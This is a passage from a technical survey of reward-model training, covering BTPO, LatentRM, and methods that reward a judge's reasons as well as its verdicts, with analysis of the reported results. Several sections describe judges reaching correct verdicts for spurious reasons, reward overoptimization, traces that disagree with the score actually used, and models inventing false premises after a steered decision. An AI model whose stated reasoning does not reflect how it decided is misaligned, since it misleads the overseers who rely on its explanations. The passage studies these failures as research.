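To differentiate the second term, use $\nabla\bar p=\bar p\,\nabla\log\bar p$:

$$\nabla\log(\bar p^++\bar p^-)=\frac{\nabla\bar p^++\nabla\bar p^-}{\bar p^++\bar p^-}=P\,\nabla\log\bar p^++(1-P)\,\nabla\log\bar p^-$$

Subtracting $\nabla\log\bar p^+$ and collecting terms leaves

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-(1-P)\big(\nabla\log\bar p^+-\nabla\log\bar p^-\big),\qquad 1-P=\frac{\bar p^-}{\bar p^++\bar p^-}$$

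The factor $1-P$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong preference. It is large for misjudged pairs and close to zero for pairs the model already ranks correctly and confidently, like the slope of the loss in a scalar Bradley-Terry model. Feng and colleagues call it the misalignment weight.

Each $\nabla\log\bar p$ is the gradient of an average over traces, with "Yes" in place of the correct verdict. From $n$ sampled traces $z_1,\dots,z_n$ of one response, the estimate is

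$$\nabla\log\bar p\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\big(\nabla\log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,z_i)+\nabla\log p_\theta(z_i\mid x,y)\big),\qquad \omega_i=\frac{p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,z_i)}{\sum_j p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,z_j)}$$

The trace weights $\omega_i$ add up to 1 for each response. Substituting both estimates into $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ gives the full gradient:

$$\begin{aligned}\nabla\mathcal{L}\approx-(1-\hat P)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(&\omega_i^+\nabla\log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y^+,z_i^+)-\omega_i^-\nabla\log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y^-,z_i^-)\\&+\omega_i^+\nabla\log p_\theta(z_i^+\mid x,y^+)-\omega_i^-\nabla\log p_\theta(z_i^-\mid x,y^-)\Big)\end{aligned}$$

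The first line trains the scoring of responses, and the second trains the writing of traces.

Suppose the judge writes two traces per response. The probability of "Yes" after each trace is 0.8 and 0.4 for the preferred response, and 0.5 and 0.3 for the rejected one. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the human choice has probability 0.6 and the misalignment weight is 0.4. For the update to traces, Feng and colleagues subtract $1/n$, here 0.5, from each trace weight. The last column below shows the result multiplied by 0.4, with the sign reversed for the rejected response.

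| Trace | "Yes" probability | Trace weight | Push on the trace's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, first | 0.8 | 0.67 | +0.067 |
| Preferred response, second | 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.067 |
| Rejected response, first | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.050 |
| Rejected response, second | 0.3 | 0.375 | +0.050 |

The judge learns to write more favourable traces about the preferred response and more critical ones about the other. If the annotator had made the opposite choice, the misalignment weight would be 0.6 and every push would be 1.5 times as large, with the sign reversed. (The paper's formula for estimating the misalignment weight has the preferred response's probabilities in the numerator. That contradicts its own derivation and would give 0.6 instead of 0.4 in this example.)

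Pointwise outcome training treats all judgments that score the preferred response higher the same, even if the scores are 0.51 and 0.50. For those scores, BTPO assigns a preference probability of 0.505 and still applies a weight of 0.495.

Because a strength cannot exceed 1, raising the preferred response's average from 0.6 to 1 would increase the preference only from 0.60 to 0.71, while lowering the rejected response's average from 0.4 to 0.1 would increase it to 0.86. Training may therefore fit the data most easily by making the judge severe. For example, averages of 0.1 and 0.01 give a preference of 0.91, although the judge would rarely answer "Yes" to either response.

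The same network writes the traces and produces the "Yes" probabilities used to reward them, so each update also changes the reward. Feng and colleagues therefore alternate between two updates. They first update the scoring part, recompute both kinds of weight, and then update the trace-writing part with GRPO's clipping. They leave out the KL penalty to save memory.

### BTPO against scalar and outcome-trained models

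Feng and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics, with 14,000 to 20,000 training pairs for each. The models had no supervised warm-up and wrote four traces per response in training, each up to 1,000 tokens long. At test time, each model wrote one greedy trace, so the test didn't average over traces as the likelihood does. The team counted any accuracy below 50% as 50%, because such results usually came from format errors.

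The table gives accuracies for models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. GRAM here is a pairwise judge that answers without a trace.

| | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry | 67.9% | 58.7% | 84.5% |
| GRAM | 68.7% | 50.2% | 81.0% |
| Pairwise GRPO | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Pointwise GRPO | 59.3% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
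| RM-R1 | 62.7% | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| BTPO | 70.4% | 61.4% | 85.4% |

The table gives BTPO 61.4% on instruction following and 85.4% on mathematics, but the paper's detailed results give 60.1% and 87.6%. The table's figures may be copying errors, since both also appear in the detailed results under smaller base models. The choice hardly affects the comparison with GRPO, but BTPO's lead over the scalar model in mathematics is 0.9 points with the table's figure and 3.1 with the detailed results.

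In the detailed results, BTPO beat the scalar model with all four base models on all three tasks. The leads ranged from 1.3 to 4.8 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, from 1.4 to 2.7 on instruction following, and from 3.1 to 9.1 on mathematics. Each test set has 784 to 1,000 pairs, so a single accuracy has a sampling error of one to two points. Several of the smaller leads could be due to chance on their own, but chance is a less likely explanation for leads in all twelve comparisons, even though the four base models share the same tests.

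The outcome-trained judges did much worse than in the papers that introduced them. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the Bradley-Terry structure. Another possible cause is trace length. RM-R1 becomes more accurate with longer traces, so a limit of 1,000 tokens would hurt it if they applied the same limit to every judge. The lack of a warm-up doesn't fully explain the poor results, because RM-R1 had one and still scored 55.0% on mathematics, or 55.9% after further training on the same data. Reading two responses at once doesn't fully explain them either, since GRAM does this too and scored 81.0%. The comparison shows that BTPO trains small models well from a cold start, but it is weaker evidence against outcome training with a good warm-up and long traces.

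An ablation with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model separates the contributions of the traces and the misalignment weight:

| | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, no traces | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Scalar model reading traces from the untrained model | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| BTPO without the misalignment weight | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
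| BTPO | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |

Traces from the untrained model helped the scalar model by at most 0.9 points, so most of BTPO's gain depends on training the traces along with the score. Removing the misalignment weight lowered the mathematics result by 19.5 points. Without the weight, the gradient is that of $\log\bar p^--\log\bar p^+$, a loss with no minimum. Cutting a rejected response's average from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces this loss as much as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01, so training keeps optimizing pairs that the model has already learned. The misalignment weight for a pair with averages of 0.6 (chosen) and 0.01 (rejected) is only 0.016.

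The traces vary in quality. When checking a simplification of $\sqrt{242}$, a trained judge redid the algebra, confirmed $11\sqrt2$ and rejected 22. Given two answers about making a cappuccino, a judge scored the preferred one 8 out of 10 for harmlessness because it omitted how to froth the milk and the ratio of coffee to milk, neither of which has anything to do with harm. As with an outcome reward, training doesn't penalize an irrelevant reason if the score is right.

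### Feeding the trace to a scalar head

Hybrid models get a number from a trace by passing it to a scalar head instead of using the probability of "Yes". According to Lee and colleagues, the first hybrid models added critiques from an outside language model to the scalar model's input, so the outside model had to run for every judgment. Critique-out-Loud and Critic-RM removed that need by training the reward model to imitate stored critiques, but the imitation loss does not depend on whether a critique helps the head rank the responses.

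LatentRM, Lee and colleagues' model, trains the traces for that purpose. A generator writes the trace, which is a listwise judgment with criteria, evaluations and scores. A second network, which starts as a copy of the generator with a scalar head in place of its last layer, reads the prompt, the responses and the trace. It takes each response's score from the hidden state just before the generator's own number for that response, so that number can't influence the score.

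The scores give the human ranking $v^*$ a probability under the Plackett-Luce model, and the log-likelihood is again the logarithm of an average over traces. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a set of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. With $\theta$ for the generator's parameters and $\varphi$ for the scoring network's, this gives

$$\log p(v^*\mid x,y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x,y)}\big[\log p_\varphi(v^*\mid x,y,z)\big]$$

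LatentRM maximises the right-hand side. Suppose two traces are equally likely, and the human ranking has probability 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other. The average is 0.6, so the true log-likelihood is $\log0.6=-0.51$, while the bound is $(\log0.9+\log0.3)/2=-0.65$.

Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood here because one trace covers all the responses. Each trace determines a probability for the label, and the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the average of these probabilities. In BTPO, each trace covers only one response, and the log-likelihood is $\log\bar p^+-\log(\bar p^++\bar p^-)$. Jensen's inequality bounds both logarithms from below, but the second is subtracted, so applying the inequality to both doesn't give a lower bound on their difference.

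Suppose the preferred response always gets a "Yes" probability of 0.5, while the rejected one gets 0.9 after half its traces and 0.1 after the others. Both averages are 0.5, so the true log-likelihood is $\log0.5=-0.69$. Computing the log-preference for each trace separately gives −1.03 and −0.18, which average −0.61. This average is above the true value, so training could raise it without raising the likelihood. A pointwise judge could get a valid bound by defining a preference for each pair of traces and averaging them. But a response would then no longer have the single strength that makes BTPO a Bradley-Terry model.

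The gradient of LatentRM's bound is simple. The scoring network trains on sampled traces with the ordinary ranking loss, as if they were part of the input. The generator treats the log-likelihood of the human ranking as its reward:

$$\nabla_\theta=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x,y)}\big[\log p_\varphi(v^*\mid x,y,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid x,y)\big]$$

Lee and colleagues subtract the group's average reward from each trace's reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, rewards of −0.11 and −1.20 become advantages of +0.55 and −0.55. A trace in the wrong format gets an advantage one point below that of the worst valid trace in its group. Both networks update at every step, and the scoring network needs no warm-up.

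### What the bound changes in training

The bound favours agreement between traces. If both traces gave the human ranking a probability of 0.6, the bound would equal the true log-likelihood of −0.51. If they gave it 0.9 and 0.3, the true likelihood would be the same but the bound would be lower. Maximising the bound therefore pushes the two probabilities together even when that doesn't improve the marginal probability, and may leave less variety among the traces than maximising the exact likelihood would.

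The table compares how strongly three objectives push the better of two traces, after subtracting the group average. The worse trace gets an equal push in the opposite direction.

| Objective | Push on the better trace | Label probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.09 and 0.03 | 0.9 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | $p-\bar p$ | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Exact likelihood | $p/\bar p-1$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
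| Jensen bound | $\log p-\overline{\log p}$ | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2.25 |

When both traces do badly, expected accuracy gives almost no signal, while the two likelihood objectives still favor the better one. This matters for long rankings, where any one complete order tends to have a low probability. When one trace does very badly, the bound gives a signal more than twice as strong as the exact likelihood does. That discourages confident errors but makes training more sensitive to wrong labels, because a good trace that gives a mislabeled ranking a probability of 0.01 gets the same heavy penalty.

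No experiment compares all three objectives on preference data. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares them on questions with reference answers, where the reward depends on the probability of the reference answer after the trace. On a mathematics benchmark with greedy decoding, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 43.3% of questions correctly after training with the log-probability reward and 44.2% with the plain probability reward. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward gave 42.7%.

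The objectives had more effect on how the models spread their probability. Perplexity is 1 for a model that always gives the reference answer full probability, and it rises as that probability falls. It was 2.2 with the log-probability reward, 7.1 with the plain probability and 13.9 with the right-or-wrong reward. But when the models sampled their answers, the model trained with the log-probability reward was right 34.7% of the time and the other two about 41%. A model that keeps some probability on every plausible answer loses accuracy when it has to draw one at random. Developers can avoid this loss in a reward model by reading its probabilities instead of sampling a verdict.

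Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested JEPO, a method with a tighter bound. It averages the label's probability over $G$ traces before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_G}\left[\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}p(v^*\mid x,y,z_i)\right]$$

With $G=1$ this is the bound LatentRM uses, and as $G$ grows it approaches the true log-likelihood. For the traces at 0.9 and 0.3, the bound rises from −0.65 with $G=1$ to −0.58 with $G=2$, and the true value is −0.51. Under greedy decoding, the team found no strong difference between $G=4$ and the plain log-probability reward, and judged the extra complexity unjustified in their setting. The looser bound may therefore do little harm to LatentRM, though preference labels are noisier than reference answers.

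In the same experiments, likelihood training failed when the reference answers were long proofs. Log-probability rewards shrank the Llama model's traces from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and the result was no better than supervised training without traces. At the start of training, answers tended to be more probable after shorter traces, so the reward favoured short traces. Penalties that preserved length made performance worse. On short mathematical answers, the traces shrank at first and then recovered. A collapse seems less likely with preference labels, because they are also short and LatentRM penalises traces that omit the required parts. Logging trace length would still reveal a collapse early.

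### Traces written with the label in view

The bound can also use traces from a distribution $q$ other than the model's own, at the price of a second term:

$$\log p(v^*\mid x,y)\ge\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(v^*\mid x,y,z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x,y,v^*)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x,y)\big)$$

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, so it is zero when $q$ equals the posterior. LatentRM sets $q$ equal to the generator's own distribution, which makes the second term vanish and leaves a gap equal to the divergence from that distribution to the posterior. For the traces at 0.9 and 0.3, the generator gives each a probability of 0.5, while the posterior gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence is 0.14, which is the difference between −0.51 and −0.65.

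Lee and colleagues considered training a separate model to write traces with the label in view, but decided against it because it would need a second large language model and could invent a justification for any label. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used that approach in *RationalRewards* for comparisons of generated and edited images. A 32-billion-parameter vision-language model wrote an explanation for each known human preference. The same model then predicted the preference given its explanation but not the label, and the team kept the 72% of explanations that led to correct predictions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student to write those explanations without the label.

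Each stage corresponds loosely to part of the bound. The filter raises the first term by removing traces that don't predict the label, and supervised training lowers the divergence by bringing the student's distribution closer to $q$. But the explanations name a winner for each quality they assess, so the filter mostly checks that an explanation agrees with the label, and an invented reason can pass. The divergence should penalize reasons that the student could never find without the label, but $q$ is already fixed when supervised training begins, so the student learns to imitate them anyway.

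Even so, showing the teacher the label helped. On a benchmark of edited images, the student agreed with human preferences 80.1% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a student trained on the same amount of data from the same teacher when it hadn't seen the labels. The teacher scored 76.3%. On text-to-image comparisons in another benchmark, the two students scored 64.2% and 57.4%. Because the second student learned only from the teacher's own judgments, without human preferences, these results show the value of the labels more than the value of explaining them. Comparison with a student trained on the labels without explanations would separate the two effects.

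### LatentRM against its parts

Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with a scalar model, a generative model that writes its scores as text, and a hybrid called MultitaskRM. All four started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used the same 43,000 training examples. MultitaskRM has LatentRM's architecture, but its generator, like the generative model, is rewarded for how well its written scores match the human ranking. Kendall's $\tau$ measures the agreement. It is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 when one reverses the other.

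The team filtered the data from a larger pool. They trained small networks to predict preferences from 220 surface features of each text, then dropped the 40% of examples that these networks predicted best, because they thought a reward model could learn them by shortcut. They also drew the in-distribution test set from the filtered data, so it contains fewer comparisons that surface features can settle.

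| | Scalar | Generative, untrained | Generative, after reinforcement learning | MultitaskRM | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's $\tau$, in distribution | 0.673 | 0.497 | 0.588 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| RM-Bench | 75.7% | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 61.6% | 66.7% | 75.9% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| PPE Correctness | 65.8% | 67.2% | 64.0% | 71.9% | 72.1% |

The scalar model beat the trained generative model in distribution and on PPE Correctness, but lost to it on RM-Bench, so this experiment doesn't support a general claim that written judgments transfer better to new data. Reinforcement learning lowered the generative model's PPE score by 3.2 points while raising its RM-Bench score by 3.5. The traces did improve resistance to style. The scalar model's accuracy fell from 86.7% on RM-Bench's easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, to 61.6% on the hard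 ones, while LatentRM's fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%.

Most of the improvement over the scalar model came from letting the head read a trace. MultitaskRM's head also reads one, and LatentRM's lead over it was 0.006 in $\tau$, 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE. Every result is from a single training run, so differences of this size could come from the random seed. The baselines were also trained with a small KL penalty that LatentRM's training lacks. The evidence for the hybrid architecture is therefore much stronger than the evidence for training it through the likelihood.

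The gains were also uneven across subjects. LatentRM beat the scalar model on the mathematics part of PPE, 92.7% to 76.1%, but lost to it on instruction following, 55.4% to 64.1%. The scalar model also ranked in-distribution safety comparisons best, with a $\tau$ of 0.929 against LatentRM's 0.850. Lee and colleagues suggest that LatentRM was weaker on safety because general and mathematical comparisons made up 70% of the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, since the scalar model was trained on the same mixture.

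The scores LatentRM writes in its traces can disagree with the rewards from its scalar head. In the test data, when the written scores put the worst response above the best, the head often ranked them correctly, and did so more often than MultitaskRM's head. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the generator's freedom to write useful analysis without having to get the written score right. This makes the reward more accurate, but anyone auditing LatentRM should check the head's output, because the score at the end of the trace may not be the one used to train the policy.

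The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps of GRPO with each reward model and had another language model, Qwen3.7-plus, compare the resulting policies' answers on 200 prompts from each of the five datasets. After a correction for length, the policy trained with LatentRM won 56.9% of comparisons against the starting policy, 58.5% against the scalar model's policy, 51.5% against the generative model's and 52.0% against MultitaskRM's. With about 1,000 comparisons, the sampling error is roughly 1.6 points, so only the leads over the starting policy and the scalar model's policy are clear. LatentRM's policy also wrote the shortest answers of the four trained policies, averaging 1,289 tokens, so longer answers don't explain its wins.

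Lee and colleagues interpret the scalar result as reward overoptimization, because the policy trained with the scalar model did worse against LatentRM's policy than the untrained policy did. But the two win rates differ by only 1.6 points, which is too little to show that training with the scalar model made the policy worse.

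## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

A judge can pick the better response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes that they froze during a presentation. One response offers sympathy and a short list of advice, while the other mentions the amygdala and recommends more practice. The judge correctly prefers the first, but only because bullet points are easy to scan. Outcome training rewards this judgment in full, so a policy trained with this judge may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

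Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict changes which judgments training reinforces. Suppose six of eight judgments reach the right verdict, but two of those six rest on bad arguments. With an outcome reward, GRPO gives all six an advantage of +0.58. If the reward also requires a sound argument, only four of the eight earn it. Those four get an advantage of +1.00, and the two with bad arguments get −1.00.

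Deciding which arguments are sound is difficult. Wang and colleagues, who measured how often flawed critiques accompany correct verdicts, labeled 49 critiques by hand and asked language models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 73% of the critiques correctly and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models instead compared each critique's main arguments with those of a human critique, the figures rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is small, but the improvement is large, so recent training methods compare a judge's reasons with reference reasons.

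### Matching a judge's reasons to a person's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, took its reference reasons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, leaving out repetitions and general opinions. The team sampled 250 comparisons from each of four areas and kept those with three to seven points.

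The judge lists its own reasons before its verdict. In a procedure called MetaJudge, another language model then compares every human point $i$ with every reason $j$ from the judge and gives the pair a match score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. A matching $\pi$ may use each point and each reason only once. For $N$ comparisons, where comparison $k$ has $n_k$ human points, the judge's rationale consistency is

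$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k},\qquad S_k=\max_\pi\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}^{(k)}$$

The one-to-one rule limits the credit a vague reason can earn. Suppose "B follows the instructions better" matches three of four human points with a score of 0.6 each. Counting all three matches would give 0.45, but under the rule only one counts, which gives 0.15. The formula doesn't penalize extra reasons that match nothing, so the team has every judge list the same number, such as five. A judge that lists five reasons can score at most 0.71 on a comparison with seven human points.

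One comparison in the study concerns advertisements for a product called Tips. The user wants the ads to suggest playing in advance and sets a "count limit 100". The human expert preferred response B and made four points:

- Response A never names the product.
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit these ads.
- Response A breaks the limit of 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

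OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B. Its reasons included B's "Under 100 Characters" heading, its emojis and its clearly labeled options. None of these matched a human point, so it scored 0%. The larger o3 model chose B because A broke the limit and omitted the name, and its reasons noted that B lacked the "play in advance" wording. It matched three of the four points and scored 75%. The first ad in response A has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them, so checking the limit required counting. Instead, o3-mini relied on B's heading.

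Across 19 models, the best rationale consistency was about 0.4. Models with similar accuracy could differ widely in consistency, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3. Scores were nearly identical whether a Qwen model or DeepSeek-R1 did the matching. Rankings were also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because a judge loses credit for finding a real flaw that the expert didn't mention. A second expert might not score far above 0.4 against the first.

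The Qwen team calls correct verdicts with mismatched reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model strategically behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. The consistency test provides no evidence of such a strategy, because a judge can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons just by favoring responses with emojis.

### Training with the matched reasons

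The team then used the matches as a training reward. Let $I_k$ be 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and let $P_k$ be the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. With $n$ human points and $m$ reasons from the judge, the reward is

$$R=\mathbf{1}\{v=v^*\}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{m}P_k I_k$$

The second factor is average precision, a measure from information retrieval that gives more credit for earlier matches. With four human points, matches in positions 1, 3 and 4 give $(1+2/3+3/4)/4=0.60$, while matches in positions 3, 4 and 5 give 0.36. A wrong verdict gets zero reward, however good the reasons are. A group of eight right verdicts can now produce an update, because their reasons usually get different rewards.

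The team trained each of two Qwen3 models twice with GRPO, once with this reward and once with the outcome reward alone. The 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy was higher with this reward, rising from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench. Because only the reward differed, these comparisons are good evidence that the human explanations added useful information.

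Outcome training alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 was 25% before training, 21% after outcome training and 37% after training with the combined reward. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under outcome training, but fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. On creative writing, consistency fell from 23.9% to 16.8% with the outcome reward and rose only slightly, to 25.3%, with the combined one. Much of the 12-point gain on HelpSteer3 may come from learning what its annotators tend to mention.

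A policy trained with the new judge also did better at creative writing. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, the policy scored 41.1% before reinforcement learning, 62.0% after training with the outcome-only judge and 69.1% after training with the new judge. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the two trained policies scored 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

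### Other sources of reference reasons

Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference reasons that most preference datasets lack. For most of the data, it was given the label and wrote an explanation for it, but for HelpSteer3 it merged several annotators' reviews. During training, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks whether the judge's argument captures the main reason in the reference. R-Align gives a reward of 1 only if the argument passes this check and the verdict is correct.

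The paper defines spurious correctness as the share of correct verdicts whose supporting arguments fail. On HelpSteer3, outcome training raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but increased its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. With R-Align, accuracy reached 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%.

References written by a model can make similar models look better than they are. On HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro's arguments passed for 94% of its correct verdicts, but Gemini 3 Pro had also written the references and marked the answers. In the Qwen team's test on the same dataset, no model recovered more than about 40% of the human points. That test is also stricter, because R-Align requires only the main reason, so the gap has more than one cause. Lai and colleagues cite strong models' low failure rate on their test as evidence that good reasons are fairly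 objective, but these models could also agree because they share habits.

In Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, a correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if the main arguments in the judge's critique overlap enough with those in a human critique. Where no human critique exists, a scalar model called MetaRM predicts the bonus from the judge's critique. MetaRM is trained alongside the judge because its accuracy declines if it stays fixed while the judge's critiques change. Giving the bonus only where human critiques exist, and rewarding only the verdict elsewhere, worked worse than rewarding only the verdict on every comparison.

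EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues, also extends human critiques to other data, but it predicts the points that a critique should cover instead of a single number. One component writes these key points for each comparison, and another marks whether the judge's critique matches, misses or misstates each one. With $a$ matches, $b$ omissions and $c$ misstatements, the reward for the reasons is

$$q=\frac{2a}{2a+b+2c}$$

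With three matches and two omissions, $q$ is 0.75. If one of the omissions becomes a misstatement, $q$ falls to 0.67. When every judgment in a group is wrong, EnGRICH gives the judge the key points and prompts it to revise one critique. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original, so the group produces an update. The prompt omits the correct answer, although the key points may sometimes reveal it.

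*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses no human explanations in its training references. A large Qwen3.5 model lists the differences between two responses, quotes the relevant passages and marks which differences matter. It then writes criteria from that list without access to the full responses, so it can't easily tailor them to favour one response. Finally, it applies the criteria and names a winner. The model never sees the label, which avoids some of the rationalization that occurs when a writer starts from the answer. The team discards analyses whose winner disagrees with the label or whose quotations don't appear in the responses.

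RightDiff's reward is the share of reference points the judge matches, or zero if its verdict is wrong. If there are n reference points, only the judge's first n claims count. Without this limit, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. Without one-to-one matching, spurious correctness rose from 5.1% to 9.4%. Training on outcomes alone raised spurious correctness to 21.6%, from 11.5% before reinforcement learning.

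The table compares each method with outcome-only training of the same base model. Gains are in percentage points.

| | Qwen team's reward | R-Align | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH | RightDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reference reasons | Human explanations | Gemini 3 Pro, which usually knows the label | Human critiques, plus predictions from MetaRM | 12,000 human critiques, plus key points from a trained model | Qwen3.5, filtered by the label |
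| Main extra cost | Human explanations and a model to match them | A proprietary writer and a 120-billion-parameter marker | 17–26% more training time, plus calls to GPT-5 mini | Two more trained components, needed only in training | A 397-billion-parameter writer and a model to match its points |
| Gain in judging accuracy | 2.2 on RM-Bench, 6.3 on JudgeBench | 0.8 on HelpSteer3, 3.9 on RewardBench 2 | 1.9 on average over seven benchmarks | 2.9–3.3 on average over seven benchmarks | 0.7 on RewardBench, 4.3 on RM-Bench |
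| Policy result | 69.1% against 62.0% on creative writing | 61.7 against 59.4 on average over eight benchmarks | Wins 52.3% of comparisons, loses 39.4% | 21.4% against 19.2% on creative writing | Better than DPO with other reward models, but no outcome-only comparison |

(The RM-NLHF paper gives its 7-billion-parameter judge an average of 64.8%, which would make the gain 3.2 points. Its seven scores actually average 63.4%.)

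These gains come from each method's own paper. Li and colleagues provide a comparison on common ground, with the same base models and the same pool of 60,000 pairs:

| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen team's reward | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

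The Qwen team's reward could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, so it came close to outcome training with a fifth of the data. RM-NLHF used all the pairs and gained almost nothing. EnGRICH did clearly better, but the comparison comes from its own paper and no other group has repeated it. When the component that writes its key points stopped learning before the judge's reinforcement learning began, the Gemma average fell to 66.7%, below outcome training. On pairs without human critiques, that component learns to write key points that favour critiques with correct verdicts, so the preference labels indirectly shape the reward for reasons too.

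There is also only limited evidence that better reasons predict better policies. Lai and colleagues define a judge's fidelity score as the share of all comparisons on which both its verdict and its argument are right. Across their reward models, this score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the resulting policies' performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. But they tested only a handful of models, and one of them, RRM-32B, had normal accuracy but very poor arguments, and the quality of its resulting policy collapsed. Among the six other reward models in the paper's table of policy results, fidelity still predicts performance better than accuracy, but by much less, with correlations that work out at 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy.

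### Does the trace explain the verdict?

All five methods compare one text with another, so a judge could learn to list the points an expert would make and still choose the winner by length. The trace $z$ would be excellent, but the verdict probability $p(v\mid x,y,z)$ would hardly depend on it. When the Qwen team rewarded reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Multiplying by the verdict reward removes the incentive for such contradictions, but it doesn't ensure that the reasons determine the choice.

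A more direct test is to change the trace while keeping the prompt and responses fixed, and see whether the verdict changes to match. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 12 general language models in *Breaking the Chain*. In one task, a model graded a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric entries true or false, then had to combine the marks into a score using fixed weights. The researchers changed some marks and asked for the score again. Averaged over the models, the original score matched the original marks in 63% of cases, but both the original and new scores matched their marks in only 46%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the drop was only 6 percentage points. On a fact-checking task, where a model can often reach the verdict without its checklist, the average fell from 72% to 49%.

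The models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to fix a judge by correcting its rubric. Some failures were mistakes in adding up the marks. Most of the problem disappeared when an external tool computed the result from the marks, so developers who want a rubric to determine the score should have a program calculate it.

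Evidence from a trained reward model is more favourable. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentGRM, a judge whose trace is a short sequence of vectors instead of words. The researchers changed one criterion in the rubric to favour a chosen response, which shifted the judge's preference towards that response by 4.58 in log-odds. They then restored the original rubric in the prompt but kept the trace from the altered one. With only the trace changed, the preference still shifted by 2.75, which is about 60% of the full effect and enough to move an even choice to 94%.

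The same experiments suggest that a judge can evaluate well without writing out its reasoning. With five votes per comparison, the 8-billion-parameter LatentGRM averaged 69.0% over eight benchmark domains, compared with 68.1% for a judge that was trained on the same data and wrote out its evaluations. LatentGRM did learn from written evaluations during training.

Even if the verdict depends on the trace, the stated reasons may not have decided it. The trace usually names the winner before the verdict token does, as *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) also found. So changing "therefore A is better" to "therefore B is better" could flip the verdict without showing whether the preceding arguments mattered.

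A model's decision can also come before its written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict a language model's final answer from its activations before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards a wrong answer changed the model's answer, and the model sometimes invented false premises to support the new one. The experiments used general reasoning tasks, but a judge that compares two responses could behave the same way.

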